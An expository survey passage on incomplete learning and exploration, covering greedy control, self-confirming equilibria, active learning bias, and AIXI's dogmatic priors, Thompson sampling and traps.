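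Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, show that the method can fail even when the range has no edge. In their example, y = θx plus random noise. The true value of θ is 2.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The learner starts at x = 1 and afterwards always sets x to its current estimate of θ minus 1, so the right setting is 1.5. After t observations, the estimate is

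(x₁y₁ + … + xₜyₜ) / (x₁² + … + xₜ²).

If the estimate is exactly 1, the learner sets x to zero. The reading is then pure noise, and the formula multiplies it by zero, so the estimate doesn't change. When the estimate is near 1, the settings are small and the readings contain little information about θ, so the estimate moves slowly and the settings stay small. In 2,000 simulated runs, 20% settled near 1 within 10,000 periods and were still there after 30,000.

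Keskin and Zeevi prove that only two outcomes are possible in this linear model when θ is constant. The estimate converges to the truth if the sum of the squared settings grows without limit, and to 1 if the sum stays finite. They prove that the second outcome has positive probability. The number of observations grows without limit in both cases, so it is a poor measure of how much the learner knows.

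A stuck learner can stay stuck even when the world changes. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ move up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, 20% of the runs again settled near 1. Small deliberate changes to the settings help. Keskin and Zeevi also prove that discarding old observations in a suitable way can prevent the failure without any deliberate experiments.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

The terms on-path and off-path come from game theory, where the path of play is the sequence of situations that the players' strategies lead to. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct on the path of play but may be wrong off it. Players can repeat a self-confirming equilibrium indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

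The lender's policy fits this definition if the applicants' repayment behaviour counts as their strategy. Suppose steady rent payers would repay 90% of the time, but the lender expects only 58%. Refusing them is a best response to that expectation, and the lender is right about everyone it accepts. In a Nash equilibrium, the more familiar concept, each strategy must be a best response to what the others would actually do. The lender's policy is not, because accepting these applicants would earn it $20 a loan.

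Some mistaken beliefs lead to actions that reveal the mistake. In Fudenberg and Levine (2008), a government that wrongly expects a new policy to work may adopt it and then learn from the results that it was wrong. But when a mistaken belief leads to an action that produces no contrary evidence, the players may never escape it unless they experiment enough with off-path actions. A lender that is too optimistic about a group will soon see defaults, while one that is too pessimistic gets no evidence of its mistake because it refuses the loans. Over time, this kind of learning should therefore correct unjustified acceptances more reliably than unjustified refusals.

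### A preference for simple theories

A simplicity prior can keep a learner on the wrong theory, but some ordering of theories also allows it to find the right one. In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) describe Sally, a commuter who checks whether a bus runs in successive 12-hour periods and records 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. She chooses the simplest theory that fits and expects the pattern to continue.

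In the basic model, the data follow a deterministic theory from a countable list, and only finitely many theories are as simple as any given one. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that a learner who always uses the simplest theory that fits eventually makes only correct predictions. Each simpler theory either makes the same predictions as the true one or eventually makes an error and is eliminated. A learner who is indifferent to simplicity is right only half the time, because there are always theories that fit the past but predict different next observations.

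Preferring simple theories takes time to help, because the learner may first have to go through many that are simple but false. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that, for any given true theory, a learner that prefers simplicity does better if it discounts the future lightly enough.

They describe this learner as combining exploitation (keeping a theory that works) with exploration (trying new theories when the old ones fail). Keeping a theory that works is not enough by itself. In one of their examples, the data are all zeros, but each theory the learner picks predicts a single 1 at some later date. The learner keeps each theory until it fails, never picks the theory that predicts zeros forever, and is right only half the time. If it instead picks theories at random from a distribution that gives every theory some weight, it will eventually find the true one and keep it. Giving every theory some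 weight is a version of the prior weight condition.

Trying a theory in this model is very different from making a trial loan, because the data do not depend on the learner's predictions. Sally finds out whether the bus ran even if she predicted that it would not. Suppose instead that she could see the bus only by going to the stop, and that her simplest theory was that no buses run in the evening. She would drive home every evening and never observe an error. The proof fails here because it requires an observation to eliminate each false theory, and she never goes to the only place where she could make that observation. She would need a reason to visit the stop in addition to her preference for simple theories.

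### Ways to keep experimenting

As a remedy, Herbert Robbins proposed in 1952 that the learner depart from the greedy choice on a schedule fixed in advance. Keskin and Zeevi also review other ways to decide when to experiment. An ε-greedy lender would make a random decision on a small fraction ε of applications. A lender that uses upper confidence bounds would act on the highest repayment rate that is still plausible given its data, so it would judge groups with few records more generously. Under Thompson sampling, the lender would draw one rule at random according to the current weights and act on it. With a weight of 0.2 on the longer rule, it would at first accept about one in five steady rent payers.

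The total error from such experiments can grow very slowly. In *Adaptive design in regression and control* (1978), Lai and Robbins try to find the setting, such as a drug dose, that produces a desired response. They measure total error as the sum of squared distances between the settings used and the right one. With their adaptive designs, this sum grows in proportion to log n rather than n, where n is the number of observations. Going from a thousand patients to a million would then roughly double the total error instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

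### When greedy choice is enough

Greedy learners do not always get stuck, and when they don't, deliberate experiments are wasteful. In Keskin and Zeevi's linear model, greedy least squares converges to the truth with probability one if θ is constant and the learner knows that it lies in a range containing no uninformative estimate. In their example, a learner who knew that θ was at least 1.5 would never choose a setting below 0.5 after the start, so every observation from then on would carry at least a minimum amount of information.

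Variation among customers can also take the place of experiments. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi prove this in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2021) for a choice between two actions, where the expected reward of each is a linear function of the customer's features x. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

λ_min( E[ x xᵀ · 1{u·x ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

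Here 1{u·x ≥ 0} equals one for customers on one side of a dividing line and zero for the rest, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, which measures variation in the direction where it is smallest. The condition means that wherever the learner draws the line between the two actions, the customers on each side must still differ enough to reveal the effect of every feature. Under this condition and some further technical assumptions, the greedy learner's total loss grows at the best rate any method can achieve.

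The lender does not meet this condition if it records steady rent payments without a credit history as a feature equal to 1 or 0. When it refuses everyone with a 1, the feature is 0 for every accepted applicant, so the lender can't learn the feature's effect from their repayments. A continuous feature such as income is more promising, because accepted applicants still have different incomes. But the lender would then rely on the linear formula to extend what it learned from them to the people it refused. If the formula is wrong for those people, the lender can't detect the error from the variation among accepted applicants.

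*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for greedy choice to succeed in a different setting. The learner has finitely many actions and a known, finite list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. The condition is that knowing any inferior action's true average reward would be enough to rule it out as the best action, because no function on the list both matches that average and makes the action best. If the condition holds, the greedy learner's average loss per round tends to zero. If it fails for some inferior action, the greedy learner has a positive chance of choosing an inferior action forever, even after a few initial trials of every action.

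The lender can refuse or accept steady rent payers. If the short rule is true, accepting is the inferior action and loses $20 on average. The longer rule predicts a profit of $20, so knowing the true average rules it out, and the condition holds. If the longer rule is true, refusing is the inferior action and earns zero. Refusing also earns zero under the short rule, where it is the best choice, so the condition fails.

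## Choosing which examples to label, from 1992

Unlike the lender, a hospital choosing which archived scans to have labelled can always return to one it skipped. This is active learning in the narrow sense, where the learner's choices don't change the cases or their labels. In favourable problems, active learning needs only a tiny fraction of the labels that random selection would.

### Binary search for a threshold

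Suppose patients have a disease exactly when the level of some substance in their blood exceeds an unknown threshold. Measuring the level is cheap, but confirming the diagnosis takes an expensive test. The hospital wants a rule that misdiagnoses at most 0.1% of patients. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* uses thresholds as the standard example of how active learning can reduce the number of labels needed. If the patients to test are chosen at random, a learner needs roughly 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, or about 1,000 here.

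An active learner instead measures the blood of 1,000 patients and sorts them by level. Patients below some point in the list are healthy, and those above it are sick. The learner tests the patient in the middle. If that patient is sick, the change lies in the lower half of the list, and otherwise in the upper half. Each test halves the part of the list left to search, so about 10 tests are enough, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The learner can then infer the other 990 labels. It ends up with the same 1,000 labelled examples as the passive learner, so it has the same guarantee.

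A similar saving might be possible for rules ranked by description length. By the Occam bound, a passive learner needs about 74,000 labels to guarantee, with 99% confidence, an error of at most 0.1% for a 100-bit rule. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so no method can always single out one of 2^100 rules with fewer than 100 labels. If every query ruled out half of the remaining rules, 100 labels would be enough. Whether such queries exist depends on the rules and the population.

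### Asking only where the rules disagree

In 1994 Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a method for any class of rules, provided that one rule in the class makes no errors. Cases arrive one at a time, and the learner keeps every rule that fits all the labels so far. It asks for a new case's label only if the remaining rules disagree about it. Otherwise it fills in the label they agree on.

In the blood test example, once the learner knows that a patient at level 3 is healthy and one at level 5 is sick, it asks only about patients between those levels. The t-th patient needs a test only if no earlier patient's level lies between theirs and the threshold. The probability of this is about 2/t. Adding up these probabilities for 1,000 patients gives about 14 tests, slightly more than binary search needs.

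How much the method saves in other problems depends largely on a number that Hanneke introduced in 2007, the disagreement coefficient. Take the best rule h\* and all the rules that differ from it on at most a fraction r of cases. The coefficient compares r with the share of cases on which at least one of these rules differs from h\*:

θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(some rule within r of h\* disagrees with it about x) / r.

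For thresholds, the rules within r of the best one are those whose thresholds are separated from its threshold by at most a share r of the population, on either side. The points where at least one of these rules disagrees with the best one make up a share 2r of the population, so θ is 2. If a class has VC dimension d and contains a perfect rule, the method needs about θ · d · log(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. A passive learner needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε.

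### When the saving is small

Now suppose the disease occurs only between two blood levels, and 0.5% of patients fall in that range. Until the learner finds one sick patient, healthy results do little to narrow the search. Random testing takes about 200 tests on average to find the first sick patient, and an evenly spaced search still takes about 100. The disagreement coefficient is at least 200 here, and it grows without limit as the range narrows. Once the learner has found a sick patient, two binary searches locate the ends of the range. A short rule with a rare exception poses the same difficulty, because the learner has to find the exception before it can ask useful questions about it.

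Errors that no available rule can avoid also limit the saving. Let ν be the error of the best rule in the class. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, prove that for some populations, any active learner needs at least on the order of dν²/ε² labels to come within ε of ν. Passive learning needs on the order of dν/ε². If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, active learning can reduce the number of labels on such populations by a factor of at most about ten, however small ε is.

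Dasgupta simulated a problem with ten features, where the best rule had an error of 5%. Active learning gave no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%, but after 50 labels it had reached an error that the passive learner reached only after about 500. Dasgupta deliberately used an idealised method that requires knowing how well the best rule fits the data, so a practical version would need more labels.

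### A better rule that the learner never finds

Keeping track of every plausible rule is often impractical, so many methods keep only one. They label a few random cases and fit a rule, then repeatedly label the case closest to the rule's boundary and refit. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which such a method misses the best rule even with unlimited labels.

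In the example, the cases lie along a line in four groups, and every available rule labels cases positive if they are to the right of some threshold and negative otherwise.

| Group, from left to right | Share of cases | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative |
| 2 | 5% | positive |
| 3 | 5% | left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | positive |

The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It misclassifies only the left half of group 3, so its error is 2.5%. A threshold in the middle of group 3 misclassifies all of group 2, so its error is 5%.

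If the learner starts with ten random cases, there is a 35% chance that all of them come from the two outer groups. The first threshold then falls between those groups, inside group 3. The cases closest to the threshold are also in group 3, and their labels move it towards the middle of that group. From then on, the learner asks only about group 3 and never about group 2, because the cases in group 2 lie to the left of cases it knows to be negative. A passive learner would get 5% of its labels from group 2 and eventually choose the better threshold.

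The learner's inference about group 2 would be correct if some threshold fitted every case, but none does. This is misspecification, and the learner uses its false assumption to decide which cases need no label. The original method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner can fail here for the same reason. If a case from the left half of group 3 arrives before any case from group 2, the method fills in negative labels for all of group 2. This happens one time in three, because group 2 is twice as common as the left half of group 3.

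In *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007) extended the method to problems where no rule is perfect. As Dasgupta explains, the new version discards a rule only when its error is clearly higher than that of the best rule so far. Thresholds on both sides of group 2 therefore survive long enough for the learner to request labels from that group. The learner still fills in a label when all surviving rules agree on it, and some of these labels are wrong. But a wrong label changes every surviving rule's measured error by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

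### MacKay's warning

*Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) describes Bayesian learners that choose the measurement they expect to be most informative. All of MacKay's criteria assume that the hypothesis space is correct, and he warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

Even with a correct hypothesis space, the prior affects which questions look informative. When every rule predicts its answer with certainty, a yes-or-no question is expected to provide one bit of information if the rules predicting each answer hold half the weight, and less if the split is uneven. In the number sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, the long rule had a weight of about 2 to the power of −20. If the long and short rules are the only candidates, the learner expects only about 0.00002 bits from asking for the sixth number. Almost any question about something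 it is less certain of would look more informative. If the long rule is true, a strong simplicity prior can therefore lead the learner to postpone the query that would reveal its mistake.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, note that MacKay saw that chosen data are unrepresentative but dismissed the problem on Bayesian grounds. The learner's choice of the next case depends only on the data so far, so the probability of that choice is the same under every hypothesis and cancels in Bayes' rule. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this argument assumes a correct model. In the four-group example no threshold is correct, and which one fits best depends on how many cases from each group are in the data.

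### Importance weighting

Beygelzimer and colleagues correct the sample by giving more weight to labels that the learner was unlikely to request. When case t arrives, the learner sets a probability pₜ and asks for the label with that probability. Let Qₜ be 1 if it asks and 0 if it does not. After T cases, the estimated loss of a rule h is

L_T(h) = (1/T) · Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) · lossₜ(h).

To check that the estimate is unbiased, first hold the case and everything before it fixed, and then average over cases from the population:

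E[(Qₜ/pₜ) · lossₜ(h)] = pₜ · (1/pₜ) · lossₜ(h) + (1 − pₜ) · 0 = lossₜ(h),

E[L_T(h)] = the true expected loss of h.

Suppose the learner in the four-group example asks for the label of each group 2 case with a probability of 10%. Of 1,000 cases, about 50 belong to that group, and about five of those get labels. Each label counts ten times, so together they stand for about 50 cases, the correct share. The method requires pₜ to be above zero wherever the rules may differ, so it cannot help the lender, whose probability of accepting the refused group is zero.

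The drawback is variance. If the learner requests the label of each group 2 case with a probability of only 1%, there is a 60% chance that it gets none of the 50 labels, and any label it does get counts a hundred times. In the worst case, Beygelzimer and colleagues' general guarantee requires 2/p² times as many labels as passive learning, where p is the smallest probability used. For p = 10%, that is 200 times as many.

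They mostly avoid this problem by setting pₜ to the largest difference in loss between any two remaining rules. The learner then gives a case a low probability of being labeled, and its label a large weight, only when all the remaining rules have similar losses on it, so the comparison between rules stays stable. If the loss counts errors, pₜ is 1 when the remaining rules disagree and 0 when they agree, as in the disagreement-based method.

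Their experiments show a useful reduction in labels, though a much smaller one than for thresholds. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, their method matched a passive learner with less than a third of the labels. A simpler version, tested on five standard data sets, used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error was lower than the passive learner's on two data sets and slightly higher on the other three, where the largest increase was from 13.0% to 13.8%.

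Dasgupta and Hsu offer another remedy, which is to group similar cases before asking for any labels. The learner picks a group and asks for the labels of random members, so the labels fairly represent the group. It splits the group if the labels are mixed and turns to other groups if they are nearly all the same. In their four-group example, random draws from the left side of the line would eventually include group 2. The method needs fewer labels when the groups match the labels well. Dasgupta found a way to divide 10,000 images of handwritten digits into 50 groups so that giving each group its most common label was wrong for only 12% of images.

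### Correcting the bias in neural networks

An online post, *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, claims that combining disagreement-based queries with importance weights solves the problem of sampling bias. Most work on neural networks continued without correcting for the bias. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 widely cited papers on active learning for images and found that only two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

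They then derived weights for the usual setting, in which the learner picks M cases without repetition from a pool of N. If it picked its m-th case with probability q, the label gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1).

Random picking gives every label a weight of 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, if the first case picked was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random picking, its label gets a weight of about 0.19. The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as every unlabelled case has some chance of being picked. It can also have less variance than the uncorrected average if the learner tends to pick cases with high loss.

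Training with these weights improved predictions in linear regression, but in Bayesian neural networks with about 80,000 parameters it left them similar or slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by two errors in opposite directions. Overfitting makes a flexible network's training loss too low, while active learning makes it too high by picking unusually hard cases. The weights remove only the second error, which had been offsetting the first. Linear regression hardly overfits, so it has little of the first error to offset, and removing the second improves its predictions.

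Their measurements support this explanation. For the networks trained on handwritten digits, the two errors were similar in size, while on clothing images the overfitting was much larger. The errors will not necessarily cancel in another problem, and networks today are far larger than the ones they tested. They still recommend the weights for estimating the error of a finished model, where overfitting to the labels does not arise.

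### People who choose their own examples

In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis (2010) tested whether choosing their own examples helps people learn when their expectations are wrong. They asked 180 students to learn which of two television channels an antenna received. Each antenna was a circle with a line through it, varying in the circle's size and the line's angle. For half the students, the channel depended on only one of these features, the kind of rule people tend to try first. For the rest, it depended on both.

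Active learners designed antennas and then saw each antenna's channel. Passive learners saw antennas that the experimenters had generated at random. A third group of students, the yoked learners, each saw the exact examples that one active learner had chosen.

Active learners were more accurate than both other groups in both tasks, but they chose examples better when the rule had one feature. In that task, their choices were reliably closer to the true boundary than random ones by the second of eight blocks of trials. In the two-feature task, their choices weren't reliably closer until about the sixth block. They also averaged only 75% correct in that task, and their early advantage over the other groups shrank over the experiment.

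The yoked learners did no better than the passive ones, even though they saw the same data as the active learners. An example that is useful to one person may be of little use to another who has a different rule in mind. Markant and Gureckis also simulated learners with a strong bias towards one-feature rules. Letting them consider five rules at once improved their accuracy in the one-feature task but not in the two-feature task, so it does not account for the students' advantage in the two-feature task.

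Later results disagree about that task. MacDonald and Frank, in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, report that a 2014 study by Markant and Gureckis found no benefit from active learning when the category did not match people's expectations. Their replication found a benefit for both one-feature and two-feature rules. For one-feature rules, the effect was 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. The two-feature part had only two blocks, so it could not show whether the benefit would fade as it had in 2010.

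MacDonald and Frank also varied the order of training. People who saw random examples first and then chose their own improved more than people who did the reverse, and they chose examples closer to the true boundary. This order may have helped less with two-feature rules, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

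## Universal agents and bad priors, from 2000

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's mixture with a rule for choosing actions. The result, AIXI, is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program can describe. AIXI sees only what follows from the actions it takes, so unlike the hospital with its archived scans, it cannot go back to a case it skipped.

### How AIXI chooses its actions

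At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments. An environment ν gives a probability to each possible percept, given the actions and percepts so far. AIXI starts with a positive weight w(ν) on every environment, and the weights fall exponentially with the length of the shortest program for it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) writes the resulting mixture as

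ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Here e stands for percepts and a for actions, and the double bar means that the environment assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions, but not to the actions.

A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Its value is a weighted average of its expected rewards, with later rewards counting for less, so this value also lies between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in ξ. Like Rothschild's seller and unlike a greedy learner, AIXI includes the benefit of information in this calculation, because it takes into account how future percepts would change its weights and its later choices.

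*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Another agent may do better in a given environment.

No program can compute AIXI's choices. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can even produce estimates that eventually converge on them. Such estimates are possible for Solomonoff's predictions, and for the choices of a version of AIXI whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best.

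### What AIXI learns about its own actions

Under any one policy, the percepts form a sequence, so Solomonoff's loss bound still applies. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that AIXI does not generally learn the value of actions it does not take. AIXI meets the prior weight condition in every computable environment, but nothing ensures that the data it collects will meet the coverage condition.

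The same gap remains when several such agents learn about each other. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. If an agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth. The agents' behaviour then approaches an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is close to a best response to its own beliefs. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the agents can still hold false beliefs about actions that nobody takes.

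Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that does not depend on the prior. An agent's shortfall is the difference between the best value achievable from its current position and the value of its own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero with probability one in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time does. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI does not meet even the weak standard for the class of all computable environments.

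*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how this happens. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives a weight of one half to the hypothesis that the second action never pays, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible i, starting from i = 0. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

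At step 0, there is a 25% chance that the second action already pays. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step's reward and can go back to the first action, which leaves a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying the second action is therefore worth at least

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Now suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The weight on "never pays" rises to 102/103, so another attempt, at any later time, is worth at most

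(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent won't find out. By the same calculation, any failed attempt at step 9 or later permanently ends exploration. This is incomplete learning, as in Rothschild's problem, even though nothing about the prior is strange.

### The dogmatic prior

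A strange prior can do much more damage. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π and any ε greater than zero, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as π's value in the ordinary mixture ξ stays above ε. They call it the dogmatic prior. The proof has four steps.

1. Construct an environment ν that copies ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν pays zero reward for ever. Since a program can compute π, this environment belongs to the class that AIXI considers.
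2. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is still universal. After rescaling, ν has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε).
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their weights unchanged, however many percepts arrive.
4. Following π has the same value in ν as in ξ, which is more than ε by assumption. Departing is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in the new mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε). This is less than ε, so AIXI follows π.

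With ε = 0.1, ν keeps about 91% of the weight, so departing from π is worth at most about 0.09. If π yields a reward of 0.2 at every step and AIXI has learned this, it will never switch to a policy that yields 0.9. It departs from π only if it comes to expect almost no reward from following it.

For the lender, π could be the policy of refusing everyone without a credit history, and ν could be a world in which a single loan to such a person ruins the bank permanently. While the lender follows π, everything it observes is as consistent with ν as with the truth. Greater patience made Rothschild's seller less likely to settle on the wrong price, but it does not help the lender. The theorem holds for any rate of discounting because the threatened loss is permanent.

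Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to simple tasks. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive average reward. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them. The prior does not trap an agent that maximizes only its next reward in this task. Whenever that policy is about to predict wrongly, its expected next reward is close to zero, so the agent gives up no expected reward by departing from it.

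Each version of AIXI is optimal on average under its own prior, so these failures do not contradict AIXI's optimality, but they do make the claim of optimality much weaker. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with one universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different one. A policy of doing nothing can score almost the maximum if the measure uses a suitable prior.

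Pareto optimality, an older standard that AIXI meets, does not distinguish good policies from bad ones. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. For any rival policy, some environment reproduces a history up to the point where the two policies differ, then gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0.

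### What a change of language costs

A universal prior depends on the choice of programming language, and the dogmatic prior amounts to choosing a bad one. In effect, that language gives ν a one-bit program and, when ε = 0.1, makes the program for every ordinary environment about 4.3 bits longer.

This change does little harm to prediction. The new mixture gives every sequence at least 0.05 times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is at most 4.3 bits higher than ξ's, no matter how long the sequence. If the actions follow π, the two mixtures make identical predictions from the start.

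The agent also needs to compare π with the alternatives, and the two mixtures give completely different comparisons. When a predictor with a bad prior makes errors on the data it receives, each error shifts weight away from the hypotheses responsible. The agent's weights never shift because its own choice prevents it from receiving the data that would reveal its error. Four bits can therefore deprive the agent of nearly all the reward available at every step.

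Leike and Hutter construct a second bad prior, the indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. For two actions, 0 and 1, their construction changes the language so that every program begins with m extra bits. A bit of 1 reverses the agent's action at the corresponding step before the environment receives it, and a bit of 0 leaves it unchanged. Since all combinations of extra bits have equal weight, the environment is equally likely to receive either action, whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same expected reward, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

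The indifference prior is easy to dismiss as unnatural because its language has no program of m bits or fewer, but a dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. Hutter had suggested accepting only languages that translate easily to and from a standard one. Leike and Hutter calculate that translating from the standard language into the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 4 bits for ε = 0.1. Translating back mainly requires a description of π and ε, which is short for a policy such as "always choose action 0". They also point out that the suggestion only moves the problem to the choice of the standard language. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define a natural universal machine from the lengths of translations between machines, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

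An agent that does not model its environment also has to choose a prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces one such agent, AIQI, which directly predicts its total reward over a fixed number of future steps. AIQI needs a prior over the rules that make these predictions.

### A better prior or more exploration

The theorem led to an online forum debate titled *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*. One commenter wrote that "pick a complexity prior" solves the problem of choosing a prior for passive agents but not for active ones. The participants disagreed about whether to repair the prior or force the agent to explore.

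One participant proposed a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices until the evidence has corrected its prior. Another asked how the operator would know when to stop. Suppose the prior favours an environment like ours, except that blowing up the sun makes wonderful things happen. No acceptable learning phase could refute this hypothesis, and the agent might act on it later.

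The same critic argued that an agent with a good prior would explore the right amount without being forced. For example, two physical theories might fit all the data, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether the agent should run the experiment depends on how likely that theory is, so no minimum exploration rate could be right for every such case. Another participant replied that finding an exploration rate that works with ordinary priors might be easier than ensuring that an ordinary prior leads to enough exploration.

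The critic is right that the proper amount of exploration depends on the prior, but this doesn't settle which prior to use. One participant guessed that an ordinary programming language, with nothing odd added, would avoid dogmatic behaviour, but admitted that nobody had shown this. Even if the guess is correct, the milder problem in Orseau's result remains, in which the agent stops exploring under a reasonable prior.

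### Optimism and Thompson sampling

An optimistic agent acts as if the most rewarding environment that still fits its data were the true one. Sunehag and Hutter proposed such an agent for general environments in 2012. The risk of punishment does not stop it from changing its behavior as long as some plausible environment gives a large reward for the change. It then either receives the reward or learns that this environment is not the true one. Optimism achieves weak asymptotic optimality, but only for a restricted set of environments.

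Thompson sampling applies far more widely. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent draws an environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight. The agent follows the best policy for that environment over an effective horizon, then draws again. The horizon is long enough to include nearly all the weight the agent gives to future rewards. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, 44 steps include 99% of that weight.

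Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, this agent has about a 9% chance of picking an ordinary environment each time it draws one. If the best policy for that environment departs from π, so does the agent. The weight of ν then falls to zero as soon as the agent receives a percept that has probability zero under ν.

Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment μ in a countable class,

E[V\*(h) − V(h)] → 0 as the number of steps grows.

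Here h is the history so far, V\* is the best value achievable from there, and V is the value of Thompson sampling. This property, called asymptotic optimality in mean, is equivalent to the chance of a shortfall larger than any fixed amount tending to zero. The agent may still make infinitely many serious mistakes, provided they become rarer. In one of the paper's examples, the agent keeps returning to a two-step detour. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall is at least 0.045 each time it is halfway through. Thompson sampling is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal.

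The theorem gives no rate, and a bad prior can still delay learning for a very long time. Extra exploration can also reduce reward. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.99, while one of 100 other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward stays with the first arm, and over 100 pulls it earns 1 unit less than it would have from the best arm. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and earns about 50 units less.

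*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent can meet it in all computable environments. An agent that randomizes its actions can, because it can keep exploring infinitely often while its rate of exploration falls to zero, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. Inq explores with higher probability when it expects to learn more. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so exploration eventually becomes rare. The proof assumes that the agent does not become ever more farsighted over time.

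| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | when exploring raises expected reward under its prior | highest average reward under that prior |
| Thompson sampling | when the best policy for the environment it drew requires it | expected shortfall tends to zero |
| BayesExp (Lattimore, 2013) | when the expected information exceeds a falling threshold | average shortfall over time tends to zero with probability one |
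| Inq | at random, more often when it expects to learn more | shortfall tends to zero with probability one |

### Traps

A trap is a part of the environment that the agent cannot leave and where rewards may stay low forever. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to 0, and nothing indicates which is which. No method of learning can do well in both environments, because the agent gets its first evidence about the buttons only after its choice is irreversible.

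For this reason, Leike describes exploration as both dangerous and harmful to reward in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). He, Lattimore and others therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. This means that an agent can behave as badly as possible for a long time, switch to the best policy, and eventually do almost as well as if it had followed that policy from the start. In such environments, and under mild conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling's total loss of reward grows more slowly than the number of steps. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes the related assumption of ergodicity, that an agent can get from any state to any other.

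The guarantees in the table hold without these assumptions but do not protect the agent from traps, because shortfall compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap where every action is equally bad, its shortfall is zero.

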